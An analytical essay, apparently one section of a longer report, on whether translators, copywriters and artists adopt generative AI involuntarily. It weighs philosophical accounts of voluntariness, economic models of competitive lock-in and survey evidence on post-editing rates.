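# Involuntary AI adoption in creative and language professions, and what it suggests about competitive lock-in

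## What counts as adopting AI against one's will?

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of human work to produce text, images or speech on request. Translators, copywriters, illustrators and voice actors were among the first workers to compete with it, since its output is similar to what they sell. Many of them now use it, and a good share of those users would rather it did not exist. Of the 573 commercial writers who answered ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 74% used generative AI in their work and 64% said they would press a button that erased it from the world. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 38% of them use generative AI and would erase it.

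Adopting AI here means using it in one's own paid work. Adoption is involuntary when the worker would not have chosen it and had no acceptable way to refuse. A copywriter who thinks chatbots are bad for the culture and would abolish them might still use one because she finds it handy, because her boss told her to, or because she can no longer earn a living at her old pace. Only some of these reasons make her adoption involuntary. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an acceptable way to refuse.

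### How the four professions sell their work

Translators mostly work for themselves or for agencies. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association and found that 53% worked independently, 37% were on the staff of a translation agency, and 9% worked in-house elsewhere, such as at a bank or an insurer. Independent translators often never deal with the company that wants the text. In the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS, 2025), they reported getting 42% of their work from direct clients and the rest through agencies. Agencies rely on networks of self-employed translators, according to the British translators' institute (ITI, 2026). But a majority of independent translators in the ELIS survey said it was virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms or general conditions with the large agencies. So when a large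 agency decides to run its texts through a machine first, the translators on its list have little chance of bargaining over the change individually.

Copywriters write advertisements, websites and other commercial text, working freelance, in a company's own marketing department, or at an agency. Most respondents to ProCopywriters' *Survey 2018* (2018) were freelancers, when the association mostly represented freelancers. In 2026, median income was £48,000 for in-house copywriters and £33,000 for freelancers. Only 5% of employed copywriters were thinking of going freelance, which had once been the usual next move for a dissatisfied employee.

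Illustrators sell to publishers, advertisers and studios, and some sell directly to the public through commissions and convention stalls. Others are salaried employees. Voice actors tend to work job by job for studios, producers and advertisers, often through an agent or an online casting site, and their contracts cover both the recording session and how the client may later use the recording. A freelancer in any of these trades can turn down a client without quitting a job, but has no salary to fall back on.

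The technology reached different professions at different times. Bowker and Rodrigues date neural machine translation, which learns to translate from large stores of existing translations, to 2016, and generative AI tools to 2022. That year the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November. Cheap voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's voice from a short recording, spread from about 2023. Translators therefore faced the technology about six years before the other professions did. By the time chatbots appeared, translators already had a name, post-editing, for correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch, usually for a lower rate.

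### The claim under test

Some observers see in these professions an early case of something larger. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many workers in these professions adopted AI unwillingly.
2. Competition was the cause.
3. No one can back out alone.
4. The same structure exists where the stakes are higher, in medicine, law, defence and the development of AI itself.

They infer from these that competition could also cause people to lose meaningful control over AI in those fields. Meaningful control here means having the information, time, skill and authority to check a system's output and reject it.

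Evidence that people adopted AI unwillingly doesn't by itself show that competition made them do it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. One artist described a boss who said employees needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company, although every department that had tried it reported that it did some things fine and others much worse. This is unwilling adoption, or at least pressure towards it, but it is hard to tell whether a competitor had anything to do with it. The boss may simply have believed in the technology.

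There is also evidence against the first premise. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) sorts creative workers into groups by attitude. The largest group made up 41% of the total, and 86% of its members said AI had been positive for their work overall. Adobe sells AI tools to these people, so the survey may overstate their enthusiasm, but it would have to do so by a very large margin for there to be no willing adopters.

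The fourth premise is an analogy, and it could be false even if the first three are true, or true even if the first is false. Hospitals might face strong competitive pressure regardless of how copywriters feel about chatbots, in which case the creative professions would be poor evidence about hospitals.

### When is a choice voluntary?

Philosophers have argued over this mostly with badly paid labour in mind. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave the libertarian answer. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The top-ranked man and woman choose each other. The second-ranked pair would each have preferred someone from the first pair, but they marry each other instead. This continues down to the last two, who can marry each other or stay single. Nozick holds that even these two marry voluntarily, because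 everyone ranked above them acted within their rights. He applies the same reasoning to a worker who must take a job or starve. The worker's choice is voluntary, however unpalatable, if the options were narrowed by facts of nature or by other people acting within their rights.

Suppose a translator's clients move to cheaper machine output and her rivals agree to correct it, as all of them are entitled to do. On Nozick's rule, her decision to follow them is voluntary, so the first premise of the argument fails for everyone in her position. But this holds only if everyone whose actions limited her options had the right to act as they did, and many artists deny that AI developers had any right to learn from their work without permission. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey gave up Midjourney for that reason. If these artists are correct, Nozick's rule might make the choices that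 followed non-voluntary. Whether a translator or illustrator chose freely would then depend on a ruling on copyright, which seems odd.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to this dependence on rights. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he pointed out that Nozick's rule implies a justly convicted criminal is not forced to stay in prison, because the jailers act within their rights. Cohen thought that circumstances force a person to do something when she has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, regardless of anyone's rights.

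Cohen added a complication that bears on the third premise. In his example, ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door then closes for good behind that person. Each is free to leave only if the others stay, so Cohen concluded that people can be individually free and collectively unfree. Similarly, a translator may be able to refuse AI by retreating to clients who still pay for fully human work. But if there are few such clients, her success is weak evidence that the whole profession could do the same. Read strictly, "no one can back out alone" is false in Cohen's room, even though most of the group cannot leave. Evidence about individual refusers therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about professions.

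Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, separates freedom from voluntariness. She defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her two cases. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impassable fence, so she is not free to leave. She still stays voluntarily, because she has no wish to leave and the fence is not her reason for staying.

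Whether an action is voluntary depends on the person's reasons for it. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that someone may know the alternative to her job is starvation and still work voluntarily, if she would keep the job even if she had acceptable alternatives. Colburn reaches the same result for people with two sufficient reasons. An action is non-voluntary only when the lack of alternatives is the sole reason for it.

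Whether someone adopts AI involuntarily also depends on what they believe. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She could safely have said no, but she acted non-voluntarily because she believed the robber would kill her if she refused. A translator who wrongly thinks every client will leave if she refuses AI is in a milder version of the same position. Surveys are fairly good at recording what workers believe would happen if they refused, but much worse at showing whether they are right. A survey can therefore support the claim that adoption was involuntary without showing whether refusal would have worked.

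Whether someone adopts AI against her will depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Olsaretti wants an objective standard, since otherwise a guest who accepts no drink except champagne would drink it non-voluntarily. Her example of an unacceptable option is going without basic needs such as food or shelter. Colburn sets the threshold at a loss so serious that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear it, and he counts harm to people whose welfare the person treats as her own. An option is not unacceptable merely because a better one exists. By this standard, a freelancer has an acceptable alternative to using AI if refusing would cost her a tenth of her income, but not if it would leave her unable to pay the rent. Giving up the profession is a common prospect that falls somewhere between these cases. Almost half of the Quebec translators had worked for more than twenty years,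 and another job would be tolerable for some of them but ruinous for others.

Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who sells his labour at any price to avoid severe hardship, and finds the same defect in both choices. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that, on her account, people can be forced without anyone forcing them. For a study of competition, this is more of an advantage than a flaw, because a market price can fall without anyone ordering it. But the objection does show that we cannot use her account to decide whom to blame.

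Bornschein also argues that if the law refused to enforce every contract that one party signed because they had no acceptable alternative, very poor people could make hardly any binding contracts and would be worse off. By the same reasoning, a translator may accept post-editing involuntarily and still be better off with the contract than without it.

### Three tests, and how they disagree

These arguments suggest three questions to put to anyone who uses AI at work.

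*Would you use the tool if no client, employer or rival did?* This question follows from Olsaretti's "because". A worker who answers yes has reasons of her own, and her adoption is voluntary even if her employer also demands it. But she might want the tool in order to outpace rivals who lack it, so a race can start among people who all adopted willingly.

The consequence of refusing AI has to be a specific loss of income, clients or employment for a particular person. An employee who could move to a similar job without AI would lose little by refusing, even if her current boss would dismiss her.

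*Would you prefer that nobody had it?* The copywriters' "erase" button is the bluntest version of this question. Because the question is about everyone's use of AI, even people who don't use AI can answer it, so an answer doesn't by itself show that anyone adopted AI involuntarily. The question is useful for detecting a collective trap, in which each person gains by using something that the group would prefer nobody used.

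| Would use it anyway? | Is refusing unaffordable? | Prefers that nobody had it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Voluntary adoption |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Voluntary adoption, possibly within a collective trap |
| No | No | Yes or no | Reluctant but voluntary adoption |
| No | Yes | No | Involuntary adoption without a collective trap |
| No | Yes | Yes | Involuntary adoption, possibly within a collective trap |

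The second row matters because people can enter a collective trap willingly, each for a small advantage, so evidence of a trap is not enough to show compulsion. People's answers will also be less clear than a yes or no. Bowker and Rodrigues offered translators "no strong feeling" and "mixed feelings" about AI as separate options, and 4% chose no strong feeling while 44% chose mixed feelings.

### The routes of pressure

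Pressure to adopt AI is easiest to recognise when it comes as an instruction, such as when an employer makes an AI tool part of the job or a client writes it into the brief. Jiang and colleagues found that artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to be in formal employment, and one of them called it "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". About as many artists had clients or employers who discouraged AI, and most of these artists were freelancers or dealt with clients directly.

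Clients can push people to adopt AI without telling them to, by paying less for the same text or picture, or expecting it sooner, until the old method no longer provides a living. ELIS describes a general move from human translation to discounted post-editing, along with stronger price pressure, especially from large agencies. A third of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey said that clients or employers now expected faster work. A freelancer under this pressure decides for herself to adopt AI, and might truthfully say that nobody obliges her to use it.

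That makes survey questions about obligation hard to interpret. In ProCopywriters' 2026 survey, 35% of respondents said that a client, colleague or employer obliged them to use AI, up from 19% a year before. ProCopywriters later asked members, in *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026), whether this meant a formal mandate or indirect pressure on rates and turnaround. The 35% may therefore mix the two. It probably misses some people whom prices alone pushed into using AI, and it probably includes others who were told to use a tool they liked anyway.

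Software makers exert a third kind of pressure when they add AI features to programs that people already depend on. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, one designer said they had not updated Photoshop "in ages" and kept having to turn off new features. Another artist had dropped Adobe's tools entirely, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work. The tests fit less well here, because someone who leaves a feature on without noticing it has not chosen it, for lack of an alternative or for any other reason. The tests apply once the person notices, and refusing then means going without updates or learning another program.

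### Adoption and displacement

Displacement means losing work or income to AI, whether or not the worker uses it, so workers can be displaced without adopting AI. In Jiang and colleagues' survey of artists, 85% had never used generative AI in their work, and 54% said it had reduced their income. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% reported losing income to a tool they did not use. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through social media and presented the survey as a study of workplace impacts, so the sample leans towards critics of AI and the proportion among all artists may well be lower.

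Copying without consent is a separate complaint from involuntary adoption. If a company clones an actor's voice from old recordings, she may have a serious grievance, but she has not adopted AI. She does adopt it if she licenses a clone of her voice for a fee per use. Post-editing counts as adoption even when the agency runs the translation program and the translator never opens it, because she is paid to rework the machine's text. An illustrator who receives an AI-generated picture from a client is a borderline case. Redrawing it is close to post-editing, but glancing at it to see what the client has in mind is not.

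Displacement still matters to the question of consent because it is often the consequence of refusing to use AI. A translator who sees colleagues lose their clients gains a reason to adopt AI.

### Three translators

The three people in these examples are invented, as are their figures.

Marek uses a chatbot to draft routine passages and check terminology. He started before any client mentioned it and would keep using it if no client ever mentioned it again. His largest agency has since made it compulsory, and he would now lose half his income if he refused. On Olsaretti's account, his adoption is voluntary because the agency's rule is not his only reason for it. It would still be voluntary if his rates fell so far that he wished nobody had the technology.

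Ines translates policies for an insurance company. Her manager has told her to run every document through a translation program and correct the result, which she finds dull and would not do unless told to. A government office across town would hire her tomorrow at the same salary to translate from scratch, but she stays because she likes her colleagues. Her adoption is reluctant but voluntary, because she could refuse the order by taking the other job, which would be acceptable to her. She also doesn't want the program to disappear, because she thinks it makes people who cannot afford a translator better off.

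Ruth is a freelance translator, and nobody has told her to use AI. She used to translate 40,000 words a month at 10 cents a word, earning €4,000. Clients now send her 12,000 words a month at that rate, and the €1,200 does not cover her rent and food. She can earn €3,000 by post-editing 60,000 words of machine translation at 5 cents a word. She takes that work, although she would avoid it if her clients and rivals did, and she would be glad if the technology disappeared. Nozick would call her choice voluntary, because her clients and rivals were all entitled to act as they did. On Olsaretti's account, it is involuntary if Ruth has no other tolerable way to earn a living. If she could teach for about the same money, she would lose far less by refusing, and her case would belong in the same row of the table as Ines's.

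## How can competition push people into using a tool they would rather did not exist?

Ruth took up post-editing because most of her old work had gone, although none of her clients or rivals had set out to force her into it. Economists have several explanations of how sensible individual choices can leave a group in this position. Each relies on a different mechanism, so a profession could fit one and not the others.

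### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a treadmill on which farmers had to keep adopting new technology just to stay in business. *Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) explains how it works. No single farmer grows enough wheat to affect the price, so anything that cuts her costs or raises her yield also raises her income. The first farmers to adopt a better method do well. As others follow, the total harvest grows and the price falls until most of the saving is gone. Farmers who adopt at this stage gain little, but if they held out they would be selling at the lower price with the old costs. The slowest to adopt usually have to give up farming.

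Translators could end up on the same treadmill. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a translator does 500 words an hour at €0.10 a word, so she earns €50 an hour. A free tool then lets her work twice as fast with no loss of quality. While few others use it, the price stays at €0.10 a word and she earns €100 an hour. As her rivals start using it too, the supply of translation grows, and translators have to undercut one another to fill their hours.

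| Price per word | Hourly earnings with the tool | Hourly earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | €100 | €50 |
| €0.05 | €50 | €25 |
| €0.04 | €40 | €20 |

Once the price falls to €0.05, users earn €50, the same as before the tool existed, and anyone who refuses it earns €25. At €0.04, even users earn less than they did originally. Giving up the tool would still leave them worse off, because a user earns twice as much as a refuser at any price.

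Translators who adopted the tool at different times could honestly disagree about whether it was good for them. One who earned €100 an hour for a year before the price dropped to €0.04 a word would take five years at the lower price to lose what she had gained. Another who adopted it after the price had dropped never had that year of higher earnings, and did so only to earn €40 an hour instead of €20.

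How far the price falls depends on how much more translation clients want when it gets cheaper. Suppose 100 translators each work 30 hours a week. Without the tool, they produce 1.5 million words a week, and clients pay €150,000, or €0.10 a word. With the tool, they produce 3 million words in the same hours, and the price has to fall until clients will buy them all. If that price is €0.05, clients still spend €150,000 and the translators earn what they did before. If it is €0.04, clients spend €120,000 and the translators earn less. If demand grows enough to keep the price at €0.06, clients spend €180,000 and the translators earn more. Widespread adoption therefore makes sellers poorer as a group only if total spending on their work falls.

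Falling food prices hurt sellers, since people who already have enough bread don't eat twice as much when its price halves. Fulton calculates that, after inflation, the price American farmers received fell by an average of 1.79% a year for corn and 1.64% for wheat between 1913 and 2004. Translation may be different, since a company that translates its manuals into five languages might well order twelve if the price halved.

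Even for farming, economists disagree about how much harm the treadmill does. Fulton himself warns that falling prices need not mean low farm incomes. In *Understanding the Impact of Agricultural Productivity on Farm Income*, Dewbre, Lenaerts and colleagues simulated a 10% rise in productivity in Mexico's maize and dry bean markets. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges. Farm income rose on average for both crops, and failed to rise in only a few of the runs for beans. They concluded that the pessimism that began with Cochrane was largely unsupported. These are simulations, and the farmers who adopt last could still lose income even if the average rises. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a faster tool must make its users poorer.

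Some people drop out because they cannot adopt the technology, whether or not they dislike it. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research, includes among them farmers who are too poor, too old or too ill to adopt, or whose farms are too small. In the United States, Black farmers fell from 14% of all farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, connect the treadmill to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. A count of people who left a profession will likewise include both people who refused a tool and people who could not afford it or learn it in time.

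### Harm to sellers and harm to society

When the price falls to €0.04, the 100 translators together lose €30,000 a week. Their clients save €90,000, because the 1.5 million words that used to cost €150,000 now cost €60,000. The clients also get another 1.5 million words that they did not think were worth the old price. So they could pay the translators €30,000 in compensation and still be at least €60,000 ahead.

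Nothing in the market makes the people who gain from a new tool compensate those who lose. In farming, governments stepped in, and Weltagrarbericht treats American and European farm subsidies as a necessary cost of getting the benefits without impoverishing the countryside. Those benefits included cheaper food and labour freed for other work.

The sum is this favourable partly because the example assumes that quality stays the same. If the faster translations contain more mistakes and clients can't spot them, clients may be paying less for a worse product. Other people can lose too, such as a reader who follows a mistranslated instruction. Weltagrarbericht describes a similar problem in farming, where the treadmill encourages farmers to push social and environmental costs onto others. The sum also leaves out how translators feel about the work. Correcting a machine's output may be duller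 than translating, even at the same hourly pay.

A translator who would erase the tool may be right that she would be better off without it. Even if every translator agreed with her, society as a whole could still be better off with the tool, and a government could be right to refuse to erase it.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a mechanism that they think harms both workers and owners. In their model, the firms' workers are also their customers. When a firm automates a task, it saves *s*, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker who did the task now has less to spend, so the firms together lose sales worth *ℓ*. That loss is split equally among all *N* firms, so the firm that automated bears only *ℓ/N*. In the simplest version of the model, where every task is equally easy to automate, the firm automates whenever *s*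 is larger than *ℓ/N*.

Suppose *s* is 3, *ℓ* is 10 and there are five firms. A firm that automates alone saves 3 per task and loses 2 in sales, so it gains 1. If all five automate, each saves 3 per task and loses 10, so each ends up 7 worse off than if none had.

| Change in a firm's profit per task | The other four keep their workers | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its workers | 0 | −8 |
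| The firm automates | +1 | −7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off when all take it. A firm is better off by 1 if it automates, whatever the other four do. The owners could all understand this and still automate. If they promised one another to keep their workers, each would gain by breaking the promise, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rivals could not easily check whether anyone had broken it.

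With three firms instead of five, each would lose 3.33 to save 3, so none would automate. The danger is therefore greatest in industries with many small competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, which is 8 in the five-firm example. A universal basic income would not change the decision, because a firm would receive its share of the extra spending whether it automated or not.

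The example relies on quite extreme numbers. In the model, *ℓ* is the part of the lost wage that workers would have spent on the industry's own products and that no new job or benefit replaces. If the wage is 20 and the AI costs 17, *ℓ* equals 10 only if the industry loses sales worth half of every lost wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also give an illustration in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of what they lose. The saving is then 70% of the wage and the lost demand only 35%, so in the simplest version of the model every firm's profit rises when all of them automate. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms still automate at a higher rate than would maximise their joint profit, and with a very large number of firms they automate at twice that rate.

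Prices fall in this model because customers have less money, whereas on Cochrane's treadmill they fall because sellers have more to sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deliberately set aside price competition, which is the freelance translator's entire problem. Freelance translators have no staff to lay off, and they spend little of their income on translation, so their lost earnings barely reduce demand for it and *ℓ* for their own industry is close to zero. The model could matter to them only through the wider economy, if layoffs in many occupations left businesses with fewer customers and less to spend on translation.

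One extension of the model, in which AI also lets a firm produce more, is closer to the treadmill. Each firm then has a second reason to automate, which is to take sales from its rivals. When they all automate, their market shares end up where they began. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that their measure of welfare, which adds up incomes and profits in money, understates what consumers gain from the extra output. They also acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for the trap to show up in the data.

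### Experiments on collective traps

Neither model is evidence that real people get stuck in this way. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know how much a user would lose by giving a product up alone, and whether she would be better off if everyone gave it up. At €0.04 a word, the translator would lose €20 an hour by refusing the tool alone, but would gain €10 an hour if it had never existed. In experiments for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students both questions about social media.

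The researchers first asked users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the user's university, and asked whether the user would want payment for this or would pay to make it happen. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. Users disagreed, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users willing to pay something to have everyone leave. Students valued navigation apps even when the choice covered everybody, so the wording of the question does not automatically make a product look like a trap.

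The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the rest may well have liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation also never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers never managed this. Participants in the Instagram experiment put its chances at 45% on average, so many of them were putting a dollar value on something they doubted would happen.

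Some people who would abolish a product also keep using it for reasons that have little to do with other users. Among TikTok users who would rather live without the platform, 40% mentioned a fear of missing out, but 33% mentioned addiction.

People who don't use a product can also have a stake in whether it exists. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that the average amount students would pay to clear TikTok from campus rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included. They add that a company can increase demand by making life worse for non-users, without improving its product.

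Parents who worry about their children's grades are a somewhat closer match to people competing for a living than students on TikTok are. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. They asked what parents would pay for a three-month subscription to an advanced AI model, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the amount rose from roughly $17 in the 20% scenario to $28 in the 80% scenario, an increase of more than 60%.

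The researchers also told roughly half of these parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower once they had to work without it. The warning changed what parents believed but not how much they would pay. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44% to 57%. Across both groups, 458 of the 993 parents preferred that no student use AI, even though their own teenager used it.

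An example, again with invented values, shows why a warning might have this effect. Suppose a parent values her child's standing at school at 100 if nobody uses AI or everybody does, but at 70 if everyone except her child uses it. She puts AI's long-term damage at 15, and the subscription costs 5. If the other children use AI, buying it leaves her with 80 rather than 70, but she would have 100 if AI did not exist. If a warning raises her estimate of the damage to 20, she still buys, because 75 is more than 70, but she has more reason to want a ban, which would now gain her 25 instead of 20.

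But the most she would pay should fall from 15 to 10. It did not fall in the first experiment. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that harm to one's own child may matter less when other children suffer it too. That is possible, but it is a rather convenient explanation. The second experiment left out a sentence about the short-term benefits of AI that every parent in the first had read, and the warning then reduced what parents would pay by about $4. It seems safer to conclude that warnings reduce demand only a little than that they don't reduce it at all.

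Parents' willingness to pay more when other teenagers use AI is unlikely to come entirely from taking its popularity as a sign of quality. Bursztyn and colleagues told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure made no clear difference to how good parents thought the product was, or to their support for a ban. However, each parent in the main experiments priced all four scenarios together, which may have encouraged them to give four different answers. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common reason was what the researchers classed as social pressure, given by about 20%.

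### Would an agreement hold?

People in a collective trap might agree to stop together, but whether the agreement would last depends on what each of them would do if the others kept to it. If every other translator gave up the tool and the price went back to €0.10, a translator who kept using it would earn €100 an hour instead of €50, so the agreement would need some means of enforcement. Many of the students would have been similarly tempted to return, because TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when the researchers had asked all the other participating students to leave too.

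Parents may be different. In a follow-up with 200 of them, a majority said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no one else in the class did. If they meant it, a class that had given up AI might stay that way without enforcement. Asking workers whether they would use a tool if no rival did therefore helps show both whether they adopted it willingly and how hard it would be for them to give it up together.

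### What to look for in a profession

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | Rates fall as more people adopt. Early users earn more for a while, and refusers end up earning less than users. | Rates hold although most people have adopted, or refusers keep both their rates and their volume of work. |
| Layoff trap | Firms lay off staff and their own profits then fall, most of all in industries with many small firms. | Profits rise after the layoffs, or the people laid off soon earn as much elsewhere. |
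| Collective trap | Users would lose by stopping alone but would give something up to have everyone stop. Their demand grows as rivals adopt. | Users want the tool to exist, or rivals' use has no effect on how much they want it. |

In Cochrane's treadmill, farmers adopt a technology and then the price falls. If agencies cut their rates before many translators were using machine output, the translators' competition to adopt it could not have started the fall. More likely causes would be the agencies' bargaining power or their belief that the work had become easier. A low rate for post-editing could result from the treadmill or from these other causes, so a researcher would need to know when rates fell as well as how far.

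The treadmill also assumes that buyers see no difference between one seller's product and another's. This holds for wheat, whose buyers don't care which tractor the farmer used, but some clients care whether a person wrote or drew what they are paying for. If enough of them kept paying €0.10 a word for fully human translation while the price of other translation fell to €0.04, a translator who refused the tool would earn €50 an hour and one who used it would earn €40. Users would then have a reason to give up the tool, and they would keep doing so until those clients had no more work to offer.

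## Did translators choose to become editors of machine output?

A translator who works for agencies often has no say in whether a machine translates the text first. The agency decides before it offers her the job, so she can't avoid editing machine output without turning down the work.

### How post-editing works and what it pays

A client sends a text to an agency, which runs it through a translation program and offers the draft to a freelance translator to correct. The agency sets the rate and deadline on the assumption that correcting takes much less time than translating. The translator compares each sentence of the draft with the original, then keeps it, corrects it or retranslates it.

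In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026), Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, says one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same hourly pay. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half, so she would have to work about twice as fast.

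The table shows what someone who used to earn $30 an hour would earn after each of these cuts.

| Speed of post-editing compared with translating | Rate cut from $5 to $1.50 | Rate cut by half |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | $9 | $15 |
| 1.5 times as fast | $13.50 | $22.50 |
| Twice as fast | $18 | $30 |
| 3.3 times as fast | $30 | $50 |

Some translators doubt that editing machine output saves any time. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the newspaper that checking a machine's draft thoroughly was two or three times harder than translating, for half the money. If it also takes him as long as translating, he is in the top row of the table. A translator who only skims the draft will be in a lower row and earn more per hour, but that may not last if someone notices the missed mistakes.

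These are a few people's accounts, and average rates may have fallen by less. But in both cases the agencies cut the rate when they introduced post-editing, so the treadmill cannot explain how these cuts began.

### How many translators had to do it?

In 2021 the Hungarian translation agency Hunnect surveyed 150 translators about machine translation. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports that 78% of those who had post-edited did so because an agency had told them to, while 14% said it was their own decision. This is the most direct evidence of instruction in any of these surveys, but it doesn't show that the translators couldn't refuse. Only 28% of those who had used machine translation used it regularly, so many of the others could probably have stopped without losing much work. The survey also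 found that 21% of clients forbade machine translation and 25% supported it.

In a 2022 survey by the French translators' professional society, which Bowker and Rodrigues cite, 57% said they turned down post-editing because it was uninteresting or badly paid. Among those who accepted it, post-editing made up about a fifth of their business on average, so a translator at that average could have given it up and kept most of her work.

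Both of these surveys describe the market before ChatGPT had much time to affect it. In *Exploring professional translators’ attitudes towards control and autonomy*, Jiménez Crespo (2024) surveyed 41 translators in the United States in May 2024, more than four-fifths of them freelancers. He asked whether they worked with some translation technologies because clients, managers or agencies required it, and their average answer was 48 on a scale from 0 to 100.

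The figure of 48 is an average of individual answers that ranged from 0 to 100, so it doesn't mean that 48% of translators had no choice. The question also covered older tools, such as terminology databases and translation memories, which store past translations for reuse. An agency that requires translators to use its terminology database is not making them adopt AI. When Jiménez Crespo asked which technologies the translators had to use, none of them named generative AI.

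Jiménez Crespo also cites a larger 2024 survey of 600 language professionals by Rivas Ginel and colleagues. About 17% of those who used neural machine translation said they were required to, as did 4% of those who used generative AI. Jiménez Crespo considers his own result higher, but it is an average score of 48, which can't be compared directly with a share of 17%. A difference in who was asked may partly explain the gap between 17% and Hunnect's 78%. Hunnect asked people who had post-edited why they did it, whereas Rivas Ginel and colleagues' users could include translators who only ran the software for their own convenience.

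The translators Jiménez Crespo surveyed rated their present control over their tools at an average of 76 out of 100, but expected only 47 once AI became part of their work. When he asked who would have control if they did not, about 73% of the answers named other people, such as software developers, agencies, clients and project managers, and 6% named algorithms or machines. That fits how post-editing works, since someone at the agency chooses the program, the rate and the deadline.

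For *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies* (2025), Jiménez-Crespo analysed written answers from 50 translators who took the same survey, some of them after the first results. Freelancers often described autonomy as being able to turn down jobs that required a particular tool. One said they had this freedom only with direct clients, because multinational clients and agencies dictated how freelancers used technology. Another wondered whether they would eventually "have to yield to more client demands", which suggests that they could still refuse in 2024 but doubted this would last.

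One respondent reported having no autonomy but being happy with the technology the team used. This person's position resembles that of Wendy in Olsaretti's example, who cannot leave her fenced city but does not want to.

### Who depended on post-editing?

For *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (2025), Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues surveyed members of ITI, the British translators' institute, in August and September 2024 and analysed 381 responses. A third of these translators did no post-editing. Post-editing made up less than a quarter of translation work for 65% of them, including that third, and more than half for 18%.

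Sakamoto and colleagues did not report whether anyone had been unable to refuse post-editing, but these proportions give some idea of what refusing would have cost. A translator who post-edits for a tenth of her work can give it up and keep most of her income, while one who post-edits for more than half of it would have to find many other clients. Most of the involuntary post-editors in this survey were therefore probably among the 18%. This is only a rough guide, because some of the 18% may have liked the work, and a translator who is struggling to pay the rent may be unable to lose even a tenth of her income.

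On average, the translators rated their enjoyment of post-editing at 2.36 out of 5, where 3 was neutral, and their willingness to do it at 2.63. Willingness began to decline among people with more than ten years' experience. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that post-editing became prevalent around 2016, so newer translators had met it from the start of their careers. They chose a profession in which it was already normal, whereas translators who started earlier saw their existing jobs change. Still, the newcomers were not keen on it. Affiliates, the most willing of ITI's membership grades, had an average willingness score of exactly 3.

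Translators who did more post-editing tended to report lower wellbeing, less control over their work and less fair pay. They also tended to think machine translation was more useful. Post-editing may have caused the dissatisfaction, but translators with little bargaining power may also have had to accept more of it. Those with a larger share of direct clients felt they had more control and fairer pay, and they were less willing to post-edit. It seems likely that having direct clients lets translators avoid post-editing, and that this explains at least part of the link between post-editing and dissatisfaction.

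The survey covered only current ITI members. It probably missed anyone who had already quit translation because they could not live on post-editing rates, so it may understate how many people faced an unacceptable choice.

### What had changed by 2026?

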